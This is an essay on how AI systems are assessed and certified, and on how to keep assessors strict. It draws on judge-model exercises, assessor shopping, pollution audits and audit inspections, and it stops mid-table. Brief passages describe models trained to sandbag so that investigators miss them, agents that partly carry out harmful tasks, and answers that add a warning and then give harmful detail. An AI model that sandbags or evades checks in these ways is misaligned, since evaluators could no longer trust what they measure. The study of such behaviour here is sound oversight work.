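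The judge often accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, someone with a lock of a named person's hair asked whether they could use it for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge passed the answer because of the warning, but the human marker failed it because the level of detail seemed to encourage the test.

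The agents in the July exercise were harder to assess because the markers had to consider a whole series of actions. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of the tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The human markers counted this as a failure because the agent had already partly complied, while some judges passed it because the agent had not finished.

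These rates are not the judges' error rates, because the human markers make mistakes too. In the February exercise, markers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again (occasion noise). In July, markers could disagree about whether the same record of an agent's actions contained any harm. Judges were usually more lenient than the human markers, but both judges were stricter than the markers on the Mandarin answers. The judges may have been too strict in Mandarin, or the human markers too lenient.

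After feedback from the February exercise, the institutes kept the judges' verdicts separate from the main marking sheet in the July exercise so that the verdicts would not influence the human markers. If some markers in February followed a verdict they had seen, the published figures would understate how much people and judges disagreed.

The July judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues note that no Indian institute took part, and that Kenya, whose staff marked the Kiswahili answers, has no documented role in running the models. The people best placed to notice these errors therefore had the least control over the scoring tools. Canada also ran no models, so national income does not fully explain who got to run the tests.

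### Unclear rules and doubtful cases

Markers disagreed in some cases because no rule settled the answer. For example, an agent that sends a patient's details to a doctor without removing the patient's name may be leaking private information or doing its job. Further training would not help two markers agree on this unless somebody first decided what the rule should be.

The right answer can also depend on a country's law. The February exercise tested whether models would help users infringe copyright, and one prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canada's markers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016, 50 years after the author's death, so the prompt no longer tested for infringement. In Britain, where copyright normally lasts for 70 years after the author's death, a marker could reasonably have failed an answer that was acceptable in Canada.

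Markers also handled doubtful cases differently. In July, some preferred to give a pass or a fail, while others more readily chose "NA", for not applicable. Suppose a judge and a human marker disagree on 40 of 156 tasks, a rate of 26%. If a more cautious marker marks half of those 40 as NA, the exercise's formula leaves them out, and the rate falls to 20 out of 136, or 15%. The judge would appear much more reliable although its verdicts had not changed.

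The agent's pass rate still counts NA cases in the total, so changing a pass to NA lowers the rate exactly as much as changing it to a fail. Choosing NA over a verdict can therefore make the agent look worse and the judge look better.

### A framework tried by its designers

Many assessments of AI systems rely more on interviews and documents than on test questions. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for this kind of assessment. An assessor interviews people involved with a system, from senior managers to end users, and collects its data, code and documentation. The assessor then grades each stage of the system's life on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for how the team worked and what it achieved. These grades determine the system's overall grade.

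Two researchers from the team tried the framework on a tool that labels business documents and another that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people and found problems, including that the company had pushed ahead with the document tool despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. Six experts heard a ten-minute presentation of the framework and generally thought it was sound and usable.

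This is encouraging for a first trial, but it doesn't show whether another assessor would give the same grades. The framework's designers carried out both pilots, and they developed the grading scale partly from the first case before applying it to that case. The scale's wording could also lead two careful assessors to choose different grades after reading the same interviews. On one measure, for example, a system that "somewhat" fits the organisation's business model is basic, while one that "mostly" fits is intermediate.

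Three of the six experts thought errors could come from assessors' skills or inconsistent judgement, among other things, and one warned that the errors could be quite severe. The researchers report substantial agreement between two team members about themes in three interview transcripts, not about the grades of an AI system.

The pilots also left half of the framework largely untested. The framework is supposed to grade outcomes as well as process, but the researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation. A real assessor without this material might have had to give the framework's lowest overall grade, "inadequate access to perform the evaluation".

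Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call for longer studies, including a comparison of teams that use the framework with teams that do not. That comparison would show whether the framework leads to better systems. Finding out whether assessors agree would require at least two of them to grade the same systems separately.

None of these studies measured agreement among accredited AI auditors. The markers in the joint exercises worked with government institutes, and the pilots involved researchers. The disagreement rates of 15% and 36% between a person and a judge model therefore don't show how often two accredited auditors would disagree about a company's AI management system.

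### What a fixed protocol could remove

Some of these differences, such as a misspelled file name or two markers using NA differently, don't help anyone judge an agent's abilities. A scheme owner could set the harness, the temperature, the number of attempts and the way assessors count successes, and publish them with the result. It could also specify which country's law applies and decide doubtful cases, such as the message to the doctor, in advance. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on such cases before marking begins.

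Kim and colleagues argue that one-off assessments may find many of the same problems as a standard framework but do not let anyone compare systems. This is a strong argument for certification in particular, because listing a product as certified implies that it met the same requirements as every other product on the list.

However, assessors who follow the same protocol will all repeat any mistakes in it. If ten institutes had used the faulty Intercode instructions, all ten would have sent the agent to look for a file that did not exist. The institutes found this mistake because people read the records of individual attempts as well as the scores.

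A dishonest developer can also prepare for a fixed protocol. In the sandbagging game, the opposing team trained models to imitate a weaker model's answers, so the investigators failed to catch them by reading transcripts and changing prompts. If a scheme had required only those two techniques, all its assessors might have been fooled in the same way.

Interviews are also hard to standardise because people may struggle to relate the framework's questions to their own work, as one user of the housing tool did. Kim and colleagues conclude that assessors must be able to rephrase questions for different people. Rephrasing will make interviews less uniform but probably more informative, since some answers would be useless if every assessor read out the same technical wording.

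### When different searches are useful

Assessors with different experience look for different faults. Most of the tasks in the July fraud exercise came from public test collections, but Kenya added ten of its own on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. An institute elsewhere might not have thought of the same scams.

Two independent searches can help estimate how many faults remain. Suppose two assessors search a chatbot separately and each finds ten faults, four of them the same. The second assessor has then found 40% of the first one's faults. If that rate holds for all faults, the second assessor's ten are 40% of the total, so there are probably about 25. Together the two have found 16, which leaves about nine.

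If nine of the ten faults each assessor found had been the same, the estimated total would be only about 11, and they would already have found 11. This would be reassuring only if they had searched independently and all the faults were about equally easy to find. If two assessors tend to miss the same faults, as the payment scanners did, a poor search can look complete.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard audit process in which auditors choose their own methods and change the scope when new problems appear. This would preserve some of the variety, but it could be unfair to suppliers, because an inventive assessor might fail one chatbot for a fault that a less inventive one never looked for in a competing product.

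The scheme owner could reduce this unfairness by letting the searches differ but requiring assessors to record each fault so that someone else can reproduce it. A second assessor would repeat the recorded steps before the supplier lost its certificate. If the fault was real, the scheme owner would add a check for it to the fixed part of the test, and the competing product would undergo that check at its next assessment.

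The record would also need to include how often the fault appeared, so that the second assessor makes enough attempts to see a rare one.

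## Who chooses and pays the assessor

In most schemes, the supplier chooses and pays its assessor. This allows assessor shopping, in which a supplier chooses an assessor because it expects that assessor to be lenient. If suppliers drew their assessors by lot, some good products would still fail and some bad ones would still pass, but a supplier could do little to improve its chances.

### How honest differences turn into leniency

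Suppose ten firms each assess 100 products a year, and 200 of the 1,000 products are unfit. Five firms are strict and pass 10% of unfit products, while the other five are lenient and pass 40%. If suppliers choose firms at random, each group assesses about 100 unfit products. The strict firms pass 10 of them and the lenient firms 40, so 50 unfit products get onto the list.

Suppliers talk to each other and soon learn which firms are more lenient. If every supplier with an unfit product goes to a lenient firm the next year, 80 unfit products get onto the list. That is 60% more than the year before, although no firm has changed how it works and nobody has lied.

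Meanwhile the strict firms have lost a fifth of their clients. They may also lose suppliers of good products who worry about failing by mistake. A strict firm can then relax its standards or shrink. The lenient firms need more staff, and new employees learn to work the way their colleagues do. After a few years, the typical assessor may be more lenient than when the scheme began.

Buyers see none of this, because the 80 unfit products have the same kind of list entry as all the others. The payment software list does name the assessor firm, but buyers can't tell from the name how strict the firm is.

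### Merchants who wanted an easy pass

About a year after the council was founded, security specialists were complaining about assessor shopping in the payment card scheme. Jeremiah Grossman's company, WhiteHat Security, was an approved scanning vendor. In *Security Experts* (Vaas, 2007), he said that some customers disputed how severe their flaws were because they needed to pass, and that his company sent them to a vendor it thought would be easier. He said merchants mostly wanted the "cheapest, lowest-quality provider". Rich Mogull, a security consultant, said companies told vendors they would go elsewhere if a vendor was too tough.

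These are anecdotes from people who sold security services, and neither man said how many merchants behaved this way. But Grossman's account is fairly credible because he admitted his own company had helped customers find an easier vendor.

The council's general manager, Bob Russo, replied that vendors had to pass an "arduous" test of their scanning tools. He also said he knew of no merchant that had suffered a breach in the previous four or five years while compliant. The case of CardSystems, a payment processor, weakens this second defence. Thieves had broken into its systems and exposed the data of 40 million cardholders. The company said it had passed an audit and received Visa's approval before the breach. A council spokesperson answered that CardSystems was not compliant because it had stored data that the standard forbids storing.

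That may be correct, and CardSystems could have started storing the data after its audit. But if investigators find a broken rule after almost every breach, the absence of breaches at "compliant" companies is weak evidence of the assessors' quality. To judge them, someone would have to check whether the fault was already there when the assessor visited. Russo said the council had neither the means nor the intention to investigate assessors after a breach.

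### The accusations against Delve

A dispute that began in March 2026 concerns SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor evaluates a company's controls in areas such as security and privacy. Delve, a startup, sells software that helps companies obtain these reports. It had more than 1,000 customers in January 2026, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

An anonymous group of Delve's former customers, DeepDelver (2026), accused the company in *Delve* of inventing evidence and writing auditors' conclusions, which the audit firms merely approved. The group said it had examined 494 reports and found 493 nearly identical, including their grammatical errors, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Delve's leaders had earlier denied that the leak behind these claims happened. The company also disputed parts of the accusations, according to Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, which described the matter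 as still unfolding.

The accusations are therefore unproven. Similar wording would not prove fraud either, since auditors can reasonably use the same text to describe a standard test. Identical descriptions of different companies' systems would be much harder to explain.

The dispute also shows why individual buyers struggle to detect rubber-stamping. A buyer with one report has nothing to compare it with, while a scheme owner that collected all 494 could find copied passages with a simple program. Many buyers may not even read their report. Mondaq warns that companies often accept SOC 2 reports without checking their scope or methods, and that purchasing teams may value speed over rigour. Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, describes a growing supply of cheap SOC audits and urges company boards to question their reliability.

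### When reputation keeps an assessor strict

The usual answer to these worries is that a lenient assessor will eventually lose its good name. An assessor that thinks only about money has a reason to stay strict if:

chance of exposure × future profit lost > extra profit from leniency

Suppose an assessor can keep a client worth $50,000 in profit by passing a bad product, but would lose $2 million in later business if exposed. Failing the product is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 2.5%. For a new assessor with only $200,000 of later business to lose, the chance must be above 25%.

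Exposure harms an assessor only if somebody discovers the fault, traces it to the assessment and tells the people who rely on that assessor's certificates, and those people then prefer certificates from other firms. An investor who bought a company's shares partly because of its auditor could react this way. A shop that needs a passing scan only because its bank requires one is less likely to. If the bank accepts every approved vendor equally, the shop gains nothing by paying for a strict one.

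An assessor also has a reputation among suppliers, and leniency can improve it. Suppliers quickly learn which assessors passed them, but buyers may not discover a fault until it causes harm years later. With AI products, buyers may never be able to attribute the harm to a poor assessment, because the supplier has changed the model since then.

### Trust seals on untrustworthy websites

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, studied TRUSTe, a well-known certifier that sold privacy seals for websites to display to reassure visitors. He compared about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its programs gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. They also installed any software the site offered and checked it for spyware.

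By this measure, 50 of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

Edelman thinks certified sites did worse because of adverse selection, meaning that dubious sites were especially keen to get a seal. An unknown site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses may gain much more from looking respectable than a famous shop, which hardly needs a seal. Edelman also checked whether certified sites did worse because they were more complex and so had more ways to fail the tests. They still did worse when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

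Edelman disclosed that he was on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, whose measure he used. That measure also differed from TRUSTe's rules, which allowed a site to send hundreds of emails a week. Some of the 50 sites may therefore have deserved their seals under those rules. But even if TRUSTe applied its rules correctly, the seal had low validity for visitors who took it as a general sign of safety.

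Responding to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a site might rewrite its privacy policy to get the seal and still offer spyware. TRUSTe's record after certification was less impressive. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

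TRUSTe's good reputation probably came from its first members. None of the 28 sites it listed in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 it listed in January 2006. (The 3.4% is lower than the 5.4% given earlier probably because it includes certified sites outside the group of popular ones.) Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in the 1990s, so he assumed they behaved the same way then as when SiteAdvisor tested them. If he is right, later, worse members benefited from the reputation that early members gave the seal, and a certifier's reputation can take years to reflect a change in its standards.

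Edelman (2006) also pointed out that certifiers receive a fee for each certificate but nothing for rejecting an applicant. Yet BBBOnLine, which offered a competing seal, charged similar fees (up to $7,000 a year, compared with TRUSTe's $7,999), and only three of its 287 sites in the study were untrustworthy. The sample is too small to be sure that the seal was better than no seal. But BBBOnLine was evidently selective even though the companies it certified paid it. It examined applicants in more detail than TRUSTe did and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints.

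BBBOnLine's stricter seal attracted few sites. The program had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote, and it later closed to new applicants, apparently because of low participation.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Edelman could not show what would happen if someone else chose and paid the certifier. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires many highly polluting factories to have a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends a report to the regulator.

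Each factory chose and paid its auditor. The state's safeguards included a limit of 15 factories a year for each audit team. An audit firm could not work for the same factory more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At the price factories paid, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

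The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new arrangement, and the other 240 kept the old one.

| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on readings | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% without warning |
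| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The repeated measurements, called back-checks, showed how unreliable the old arrangement was. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of their readings just under the limit, but only 19% of the back-checks fell there. Perhaps they thought a reading just under the limit would attract less attention than a very low one.

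Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80% but did not end them, since auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

Some firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations at the factories assigned to it than at those that had hired it. So better auditors choosing to join the new arrangement does not explain the result. This suggests that much of the false reporting came from incentives rather than a lack of skill.

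Factories in the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The result is also partly due to a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

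### Why no single change can take the credit

Every factory in the new arrangement got random assignment and the other changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from each. To separate the effects, the researchers would have needed a different group of factories for each change, and they had too few factories to get useful results that way.

They also argue that some parts would work badly alone. If a scheme paid auditors more but let factories choose them, a factory could still pick a lenient auditor, who would keep the extra money. If it added only back-checks, auditors known for leniency would still win business. If it assigned auditors at random but paid them too little, they would still have a reason to skip measurements.

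There is some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new arrangement. When its auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, the pollution they reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to that reported under the old arrangement. However, the researchers did not introduce this pay at random, so another change at the same time could have caused part of the rise. Auditors under the old arrangement also became more accurate after a back-check at one of their factories, perhaps because they realised that it could happen again.

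A scheme owner who copies only random assignment therefore cannot promise an 80% reduction in false reports. AI schemes should also be cautious because their assessors often don't have an agreed measure to repeat, whereas a second laboratory can repeat a pollution reading within days and both sides agree on what it measures. Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory or cut off its electricity, so factories had a strong reason to respond to honest reports.

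### What each remedy leaves open

A supplier that wants a lenient result has a way round most remedies when a scheme uses them alone.

| Remedy | What the supplier could still do |
|---|---|
| The scheme assigns the assessor | Offer the assessor money or later work |
| A central pool pays | Choose a lenient assessor, if the scheme still allows a choice |
| An insurer pays | Buy cover from an insurer that hires lenient assessors |
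| Buyers pay | Give their assessor little access to the product |
| Mandatory rotation | Choose a lenient successor |
| Disclosure of failed attempts | Get an informal review before the official attempt |
| Published pass rates | Use them to find the most lenient assessor |

**Assignment** of assessors by the scheme owner is the most direct way to counter assessor shopping, but it takes some useful choices away from suppliers. A hospital software company may want an assessor who understands medicine, and random assignment could send it a banking specialist, so the owner would have to draw only from firms with the right skills. Assigned firms also no longer need to please anyone to get work, so some may become slow or careless unless the owner checks their work.

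Assigning products to assessors would make published pass rates more useful. Every assessor would get a similar mix of products, so a lasting difference in pass rates would reflect strictness rather than the quality of an assessor's clients. Detecting a difference in strictness takes many products. If two equally strict assessors each examine 20 products and pass 80% on average, their rates could differ by 25 percentage points through chance. With 200 products each, the difference would usually be below eight points.

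**Pooled fees** require the scheme owner, rather than the supplier, to work out the price of an assessment. A flat fee that suits a simple chatbot would be too low for an agent with many tools, and the agent's assessor would be tempted to cut the work short. The owner therefore needs several fee levels and some knowledge of what a proper assessment costs. Upfront payment, which New York's attorney general negotiated with credit rating agencies in 2008, is a weaker alternative. It stops a client from withholding the fee after a bad result, but the client can still hire someone else next time.

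Brundage and colleagues list several other sources of money, including insurers, regulators' funds, levies on the industry and business customers in high-stakes sectors. They recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence, but they think **payment by insurers or regulators** deserves particular attention. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it should want an accurate report. (Two of the paper's 48 authors work for AIUC, which insures AI agents.)

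The insurer's interest in preventing harm is limited. If a policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer has little reason to care whether a system might cause $20 million or $2 billion of harm. It may also reasonably choose to cover a dangerous system at a higher premium, but that does not protect the people the system might injure.

**Payment by buyers** has some support from research on credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The difference between the ratings was larger when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Buyers of AI would have trouble sharing the bill, though. If 200 hospitals want a test of the same chatbot, each would prefer to wait for another to pay.

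**Mandatory rotation** can prevent an assessor from becoming too familiar with a client. In the supply-chain audits that Short and colleagues studied, teams with a returning auditor reported about 4% fewer violations. But Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting. Each new assessor also has to learn the system, which makes the first assessment more expensive and perhaps worse. Three former heads of America's financial markets regulator supported mandatory rotation of company auditors in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

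**Disclosure of failed attempts** is cheaper. Assessors would register each job with the scheme owner before starting, and the list would show earlier attempts and what the supplier changed after each one. A supplier could then no longer try several assessors and show only the best result. However, a supplier who found and fixed a serious fault might appear worse than one who never checked for faults. A scheme could reduce this unfairness by removing a failure from the list once the same assessor had confirmed the repair.

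### Few assessors and few developers

Random assignment needs several firms that can do the same job. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time employees working on the safety of frontier models. METR had about 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which mainly tests for deception, had 15 to 20. If only two organisations can test for deception and one has no time, the scheme owner has no choice of assessor. A rotation rule would send the same few clients back and forth between the two.

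A developer in this market can't do much assessor shopping either. But it can often avoid an audit altogether, and it can influence assessors in other ways. An assessor with four equally large clients loses a quarter of its income if one leaves. Even a non-profit that takes no fee needs access to models, which developers mostly grant voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may soften their conclusions to avoid losing access to future models.

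Central payment alone would therefore leave a developer with considerable power over its assessor. The scheme would also have to guarantee access, for example through standard terms that stop a developer from cutting off an assessor over a critical report. Those terms should cover computing credits as well as fees, since a large test can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

A pool would be fairly easy to fund. A levy of 0.01% on developers with a combined revenue of $50 billion would raise $5 million a year, enough for eight to 16 limited audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. But two or three developers might provide most of the money. Any of them could threaten to leave a voluntary pool after a bad report, so the levy would have to be compulsory or the developers would have to commit to it for several years.

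With only a few dozen engagements a year, pass rates would be almost meaningless, but disclosure would work well. A scheme owner could publish details of every engagement, including who paid, what access the assessor had and why the work ended. Contracts now often restrict what assessors may say, so outsiders may not learn that a developer dropped an assessor after an unwelcome result. With so few engagements, publishing them all would cost very little, and a sudden change of assessor would be easy to notice.

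Compulsory audits would make it harder for a developer to avoid a strict assessor by going without an audit, but they would also create customers who want only an acceptable report. New firms would enter the market to serve these customers, and some would probably compete by offering low prices and lenient assessments. A legislature that requires audits should therefore decide at the same time who assigns and pays the assessors, before developers and assessors get used to choosing each other.

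## How the assessors themselves are checked

Assigning assessors and paying them from a pool gives them less reason to be lenient, but an assigned assessor can still be careless or lack the necessary expertise, so the scheme owner has to check its work. Reading what the assessor wrote is the cheapest check but also the weakest, and the payment card council relies mainly on it.

### What the payment card council reviews

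PCI SSC began its quality programme for assessor firms in 2008, according to SC Magazine. Under the March 2021 edition of its requirements for these firms, council staff may audit a firm at any time and visit it at the firm's expense. They ask for its quality manual, its policy on keeping evidence, some redacted Reports on Compliance, and the working papers that record what the assessors did. They then judge whether the firm follows its own quality procedures and whether its work meets the council's baseline. Each firm also completes a yearly questionnaire about its quality controls.

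This way, reviewers can catch a report that says a merchant meets a requirement without citing any evidence, contradicts itself, or repeats paragraphs from a report on a different merchant. Bob Russo, then the council's general manager, told SC Magazine that reviewers studied the evidence to make sure firms were not "rubber-stamping" reports.

But reviewers see only what the assessor recorded. Suppose one of a merchant's 41 servers, an old machine missing from the inventory, stores card numbers without encryption. The assessor picks five servers from the inventory, tests them properly and writes up the results. A reviewer could read the whole report and find no mistake. A better assessor would have searched the network for unlisted machines, but the reviewer will notice the missing search only if the council's procedures call for one.

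### Remediation, revocation and the case of CSO

A firm that falls short may enter remediation, a period in which it has to improve under the council's supervision. A poor quality audit, a broken rule, or complaints from customers or card brands can lead to remediation. The PCI Security Standards Council's *QSA Remediation Statement* gives the examples of poor documentation in a series of reports, an internal quality programme that is not fully working, and lapsed insurance. The council can discover all of these without looking at any merchant's systems.

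A firm in remediation signs an agreement and pays a fee, and the council marks the firm's entry on the public list "In Remediation" in red. The firm can normally keep assessing merchants. The council says that remediation does not nullify a firm's knowledge of the standard, and that it has full confidence in every firm it lists. A bank that sees the red text can't tell whether the firm forgot to renew its insurance or passed merchants without evidence, and the council refers questions about a firm's status to the firm itself.

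The council revokes the accreditation of a firm that refuses remediation or fails to complete it. It can also do so without offering remediation, for example for plagiarised reports or cheating in an exam. The firm has 30 days to appeal by post to the council's own programme manager. After revocation, the council removes the firm from the list. The firm can reapply after 180 days, or after two years if the revocation was over the quality of its work.

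On 3 August 2011 the council revoked the status of CSO, a firm that assessed both merchants and payment software. CSO had not corrected its deficiencies to the council's satisfaction, but the council did not say what they were. This was probably the first revocation, since Richard Mackey, vice president of consulting at another assessor firm, told SC Magazine he had not heard of any others.

Mackey reported in Dark Reading that CSO's customers who were waiting for the council to confirm an assessment had to find a new assessor. Those already validated kept their status, although the council recommended that they hire another firm to review their practices. A shop could therefore still find software on the list that CSO had assessed, but could not tell whether CSO had assessed it properly. A scheme owner that revokes a firm for poor work should mark the affected entries and have another firm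 repeat the assessments, starting with the products that could do the most harm.

The council does not appear to have published how many firms it has sanctioned since 2011. Its list shows which firms are currently in remediation, but revoked firms no longer appear on it. Even if revocations have been rare, relying parties can't tell whether that is because the assessors were good or because the reviews were lax.

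### Inspections of company auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) publishes far more about the firms it checks. The United States created it after the Enron accounting scandal to set standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspect their work. It inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies and every three years otherwise, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025).

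The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes how this works at one of the largest firms. Inspectors reviewed parts of 64 audits. They selected 48 because of their risks and 12 at random, and a team that studies particular topics, such as work sent to offshore centres, selected the other four. In each audit, inspectors concentrated on the difficult areas. The PCAOB warns that the results do not represent the firm's work as a whole.

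The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A deficiency", meaning the auditor signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. Deloitte had three such audits in 2025. In one, it tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices that a consumer goods company used to record part of its revenue.

The company's revenue figure may still have been correct. Inspectors often can't tell, because they have no direct access to the company's books, only the auditor's retained file and the company's public statements. They can establish that the auditor lacked evidence for a conclusion, but if the file looks complete, they are much less likely to notice a fraud that the auditor never suspected.

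All three deficient audits came from the risk-based selection, as did all those from 2024. None of the 24 audits that inspectors selected at random in those two years had a Part I.A deficiency. But with so few random selections, the true rate across Deloitte's audits could still be as high as 12%.

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates for the six largest firms.

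| Firm | Audits inspected in 2025 | Deficient in 2023 | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 64 | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 64 | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 64 | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 64 | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| These four together | 256 | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 27 | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 29 | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Across all inspected firms, the audit deficiency rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters. A PCAOB staff report described further improvement at a broad range of firms in 2025, according to *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026). Audits of brokerage firms did much worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

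### Better auditors or gentler inspectors

EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. A critic writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, 2026) doubts that better auditing explains the whole drop in the four firms' rate from 20% to 8%. He puts the odds that the drop was due to chance alone at one in 14,000, a figure that an AI model calculated and he checked. If earlier trends had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%.

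The critic suspects that the regulator has become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can also privately challenge draft findings with the board and then privately ask the SEC to review the final ones. The critic admits that his explanation is speculative, and he has no direct evidence that anyone removed a finding.

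Audit firms have made a similar complaint in the other direction, arguing privately that the deficiency rate rose after the pandemic partly because inspectors had begun to record minor errors, according to an article republished by caalley, an Indian accountancy site. Both sides may be partly right, because the rate depends on how strict the inspectors are as well as on how good the auditors are. International data don't settle the matter either. A survey of audit regulators found slightly more audits with problems in 2025 than in 2024, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

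The regulator could investigate this by giving its current inspectors some audit files from 2023 without the original findings. If they found about as many deficiencies as their predecessors had, better auditing would explain the fall. If they found far fewer, the way inspectors judge audits had probably changed. An AI scheme should include such repeat inspections from the start, or its operators will not know what a trend in their figures means.

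The PCAOB now plans to examine individual files less and firms' quality-control systems more. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the SEC approved amendments to the rule behind this change on 2 November 2026. A regulator that examines a firm's system may find the cause of many bad audits at once, but only if it knows which procedures lead to good audits. In AI assessment, there is little evidence on that yet. An AI scheme that inspected only quality manuals could approve a well-organised firm whose tests don't work.

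### Checks that can find a missed fault

UKAS witnesses assessments, which can reveal skipped steps that don't appear in the file. But a witness who only follows the assessor around will also miss any unlisted server that the assessor misses.

A **proficiency test** lets the examiner count the planted faults that an assessor missed. But the assessor knows it is being tested, so it may send its best people and give them extra time. The result therefore shows what the firm can do, which may be better than the work its clients usually get.

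**Hidden test cases** measure how well assessors do their ordinary work, because they think the case is a real job. Approved payment scanners had all passed the council's announced test, yet they missed planted flaws when researchers hired them to certify a shop. An AI assessor would be harder to deceive with an invented company, since it would expect staff to interview and a product with customers. The scheme owner would therefore need a real developer to submit a version of its product with a planted fault and keep that version away from customers. Assessors would have to agree to such tests when they joined the scheme.

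Examiners can plant only the faults they think of. **Re-performance**, in which a second assessor repeats the assessment of a real client's system, can find faults that nobody planted. This is how unannounced repeats of pollution readings exposed the false reports in Gujarat. An AI supplier would have to keep a frozen copy of the assessed version so that both assessors examine the same product. The second assessor should not see the first one's findings until it has finished its own assessment.

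The scheme owner should randomly choose which assessments to repeat, and only after receiving the first report. Even a low rate of repeats would reach most firms. If the owner repeated 5% of assessments, a firm that did 40 a year would have an 87% chance of at least one repeat. If the second assessor finds a fault that the first did not report, and someone else can reproduce it, the scheme owner has clear evidence that the first assessor missed it. If the second assessor finds no new faults, both may still have overlooked the same one.

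**Comparison with later incidents** is the only check based on the harm that relying parties worry about, but it is slow. Suppose 1% of one firm's certified products and 3% of another's cause a serious incident each year, and each firm has 50 products on the list. The worse firm has a 22% chance of a year without any incident. Investigators would also need the frozen copy to tell whether the fault was present at the assessment or introduced by a later update. Incidents can show that a whole scheme is testing for the wrong things, but a scheme owner that waited for them would remove bad assessors far too late.

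### A proficiency test for AI assessors

An AI scheme could run a proficiency test almost at once, whereas most of these checks would need cooperation from developers or a long history of assessments. The examiner would turn an openly available language model, which it could use without a developer's permission, into a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It would then prepare ten versions of the chatbot and give each assessor firm the same written claims to check, for example that the chatbot never recommends more than the maximum dose and never reveals another patient's data.

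Of the ten versions, six would contain a planted fault and four would be clean. One faulty version might give a dangerous dose for a single drug, and another might leak patient data when the user writes in Portuguese. The clean versions would have odd but harmless habits, a precaution that researchers also took in a game about hidden abilities. Two versions, one faulty and one clean, would be near copies of others in the set, to show whether a firm reaches the same verdict twice.

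Each firm would receive all ten versions in a random order under meaningless names, with the same access, time and computing budget. It would report a verdict on each version and the steps to reproduce any fault, since otherwise it could gain credit by guessing. The examiner would follow those steps before counting a reported fault as a false alarm, because a "clean" version may contain a fault that the examiner overlooked.

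Here are invented results for three firms:

| Firm | Faulty versions missed (of 6) | Clean versions failed (of 4) | Pairs of copies given the same verdict (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 2 |
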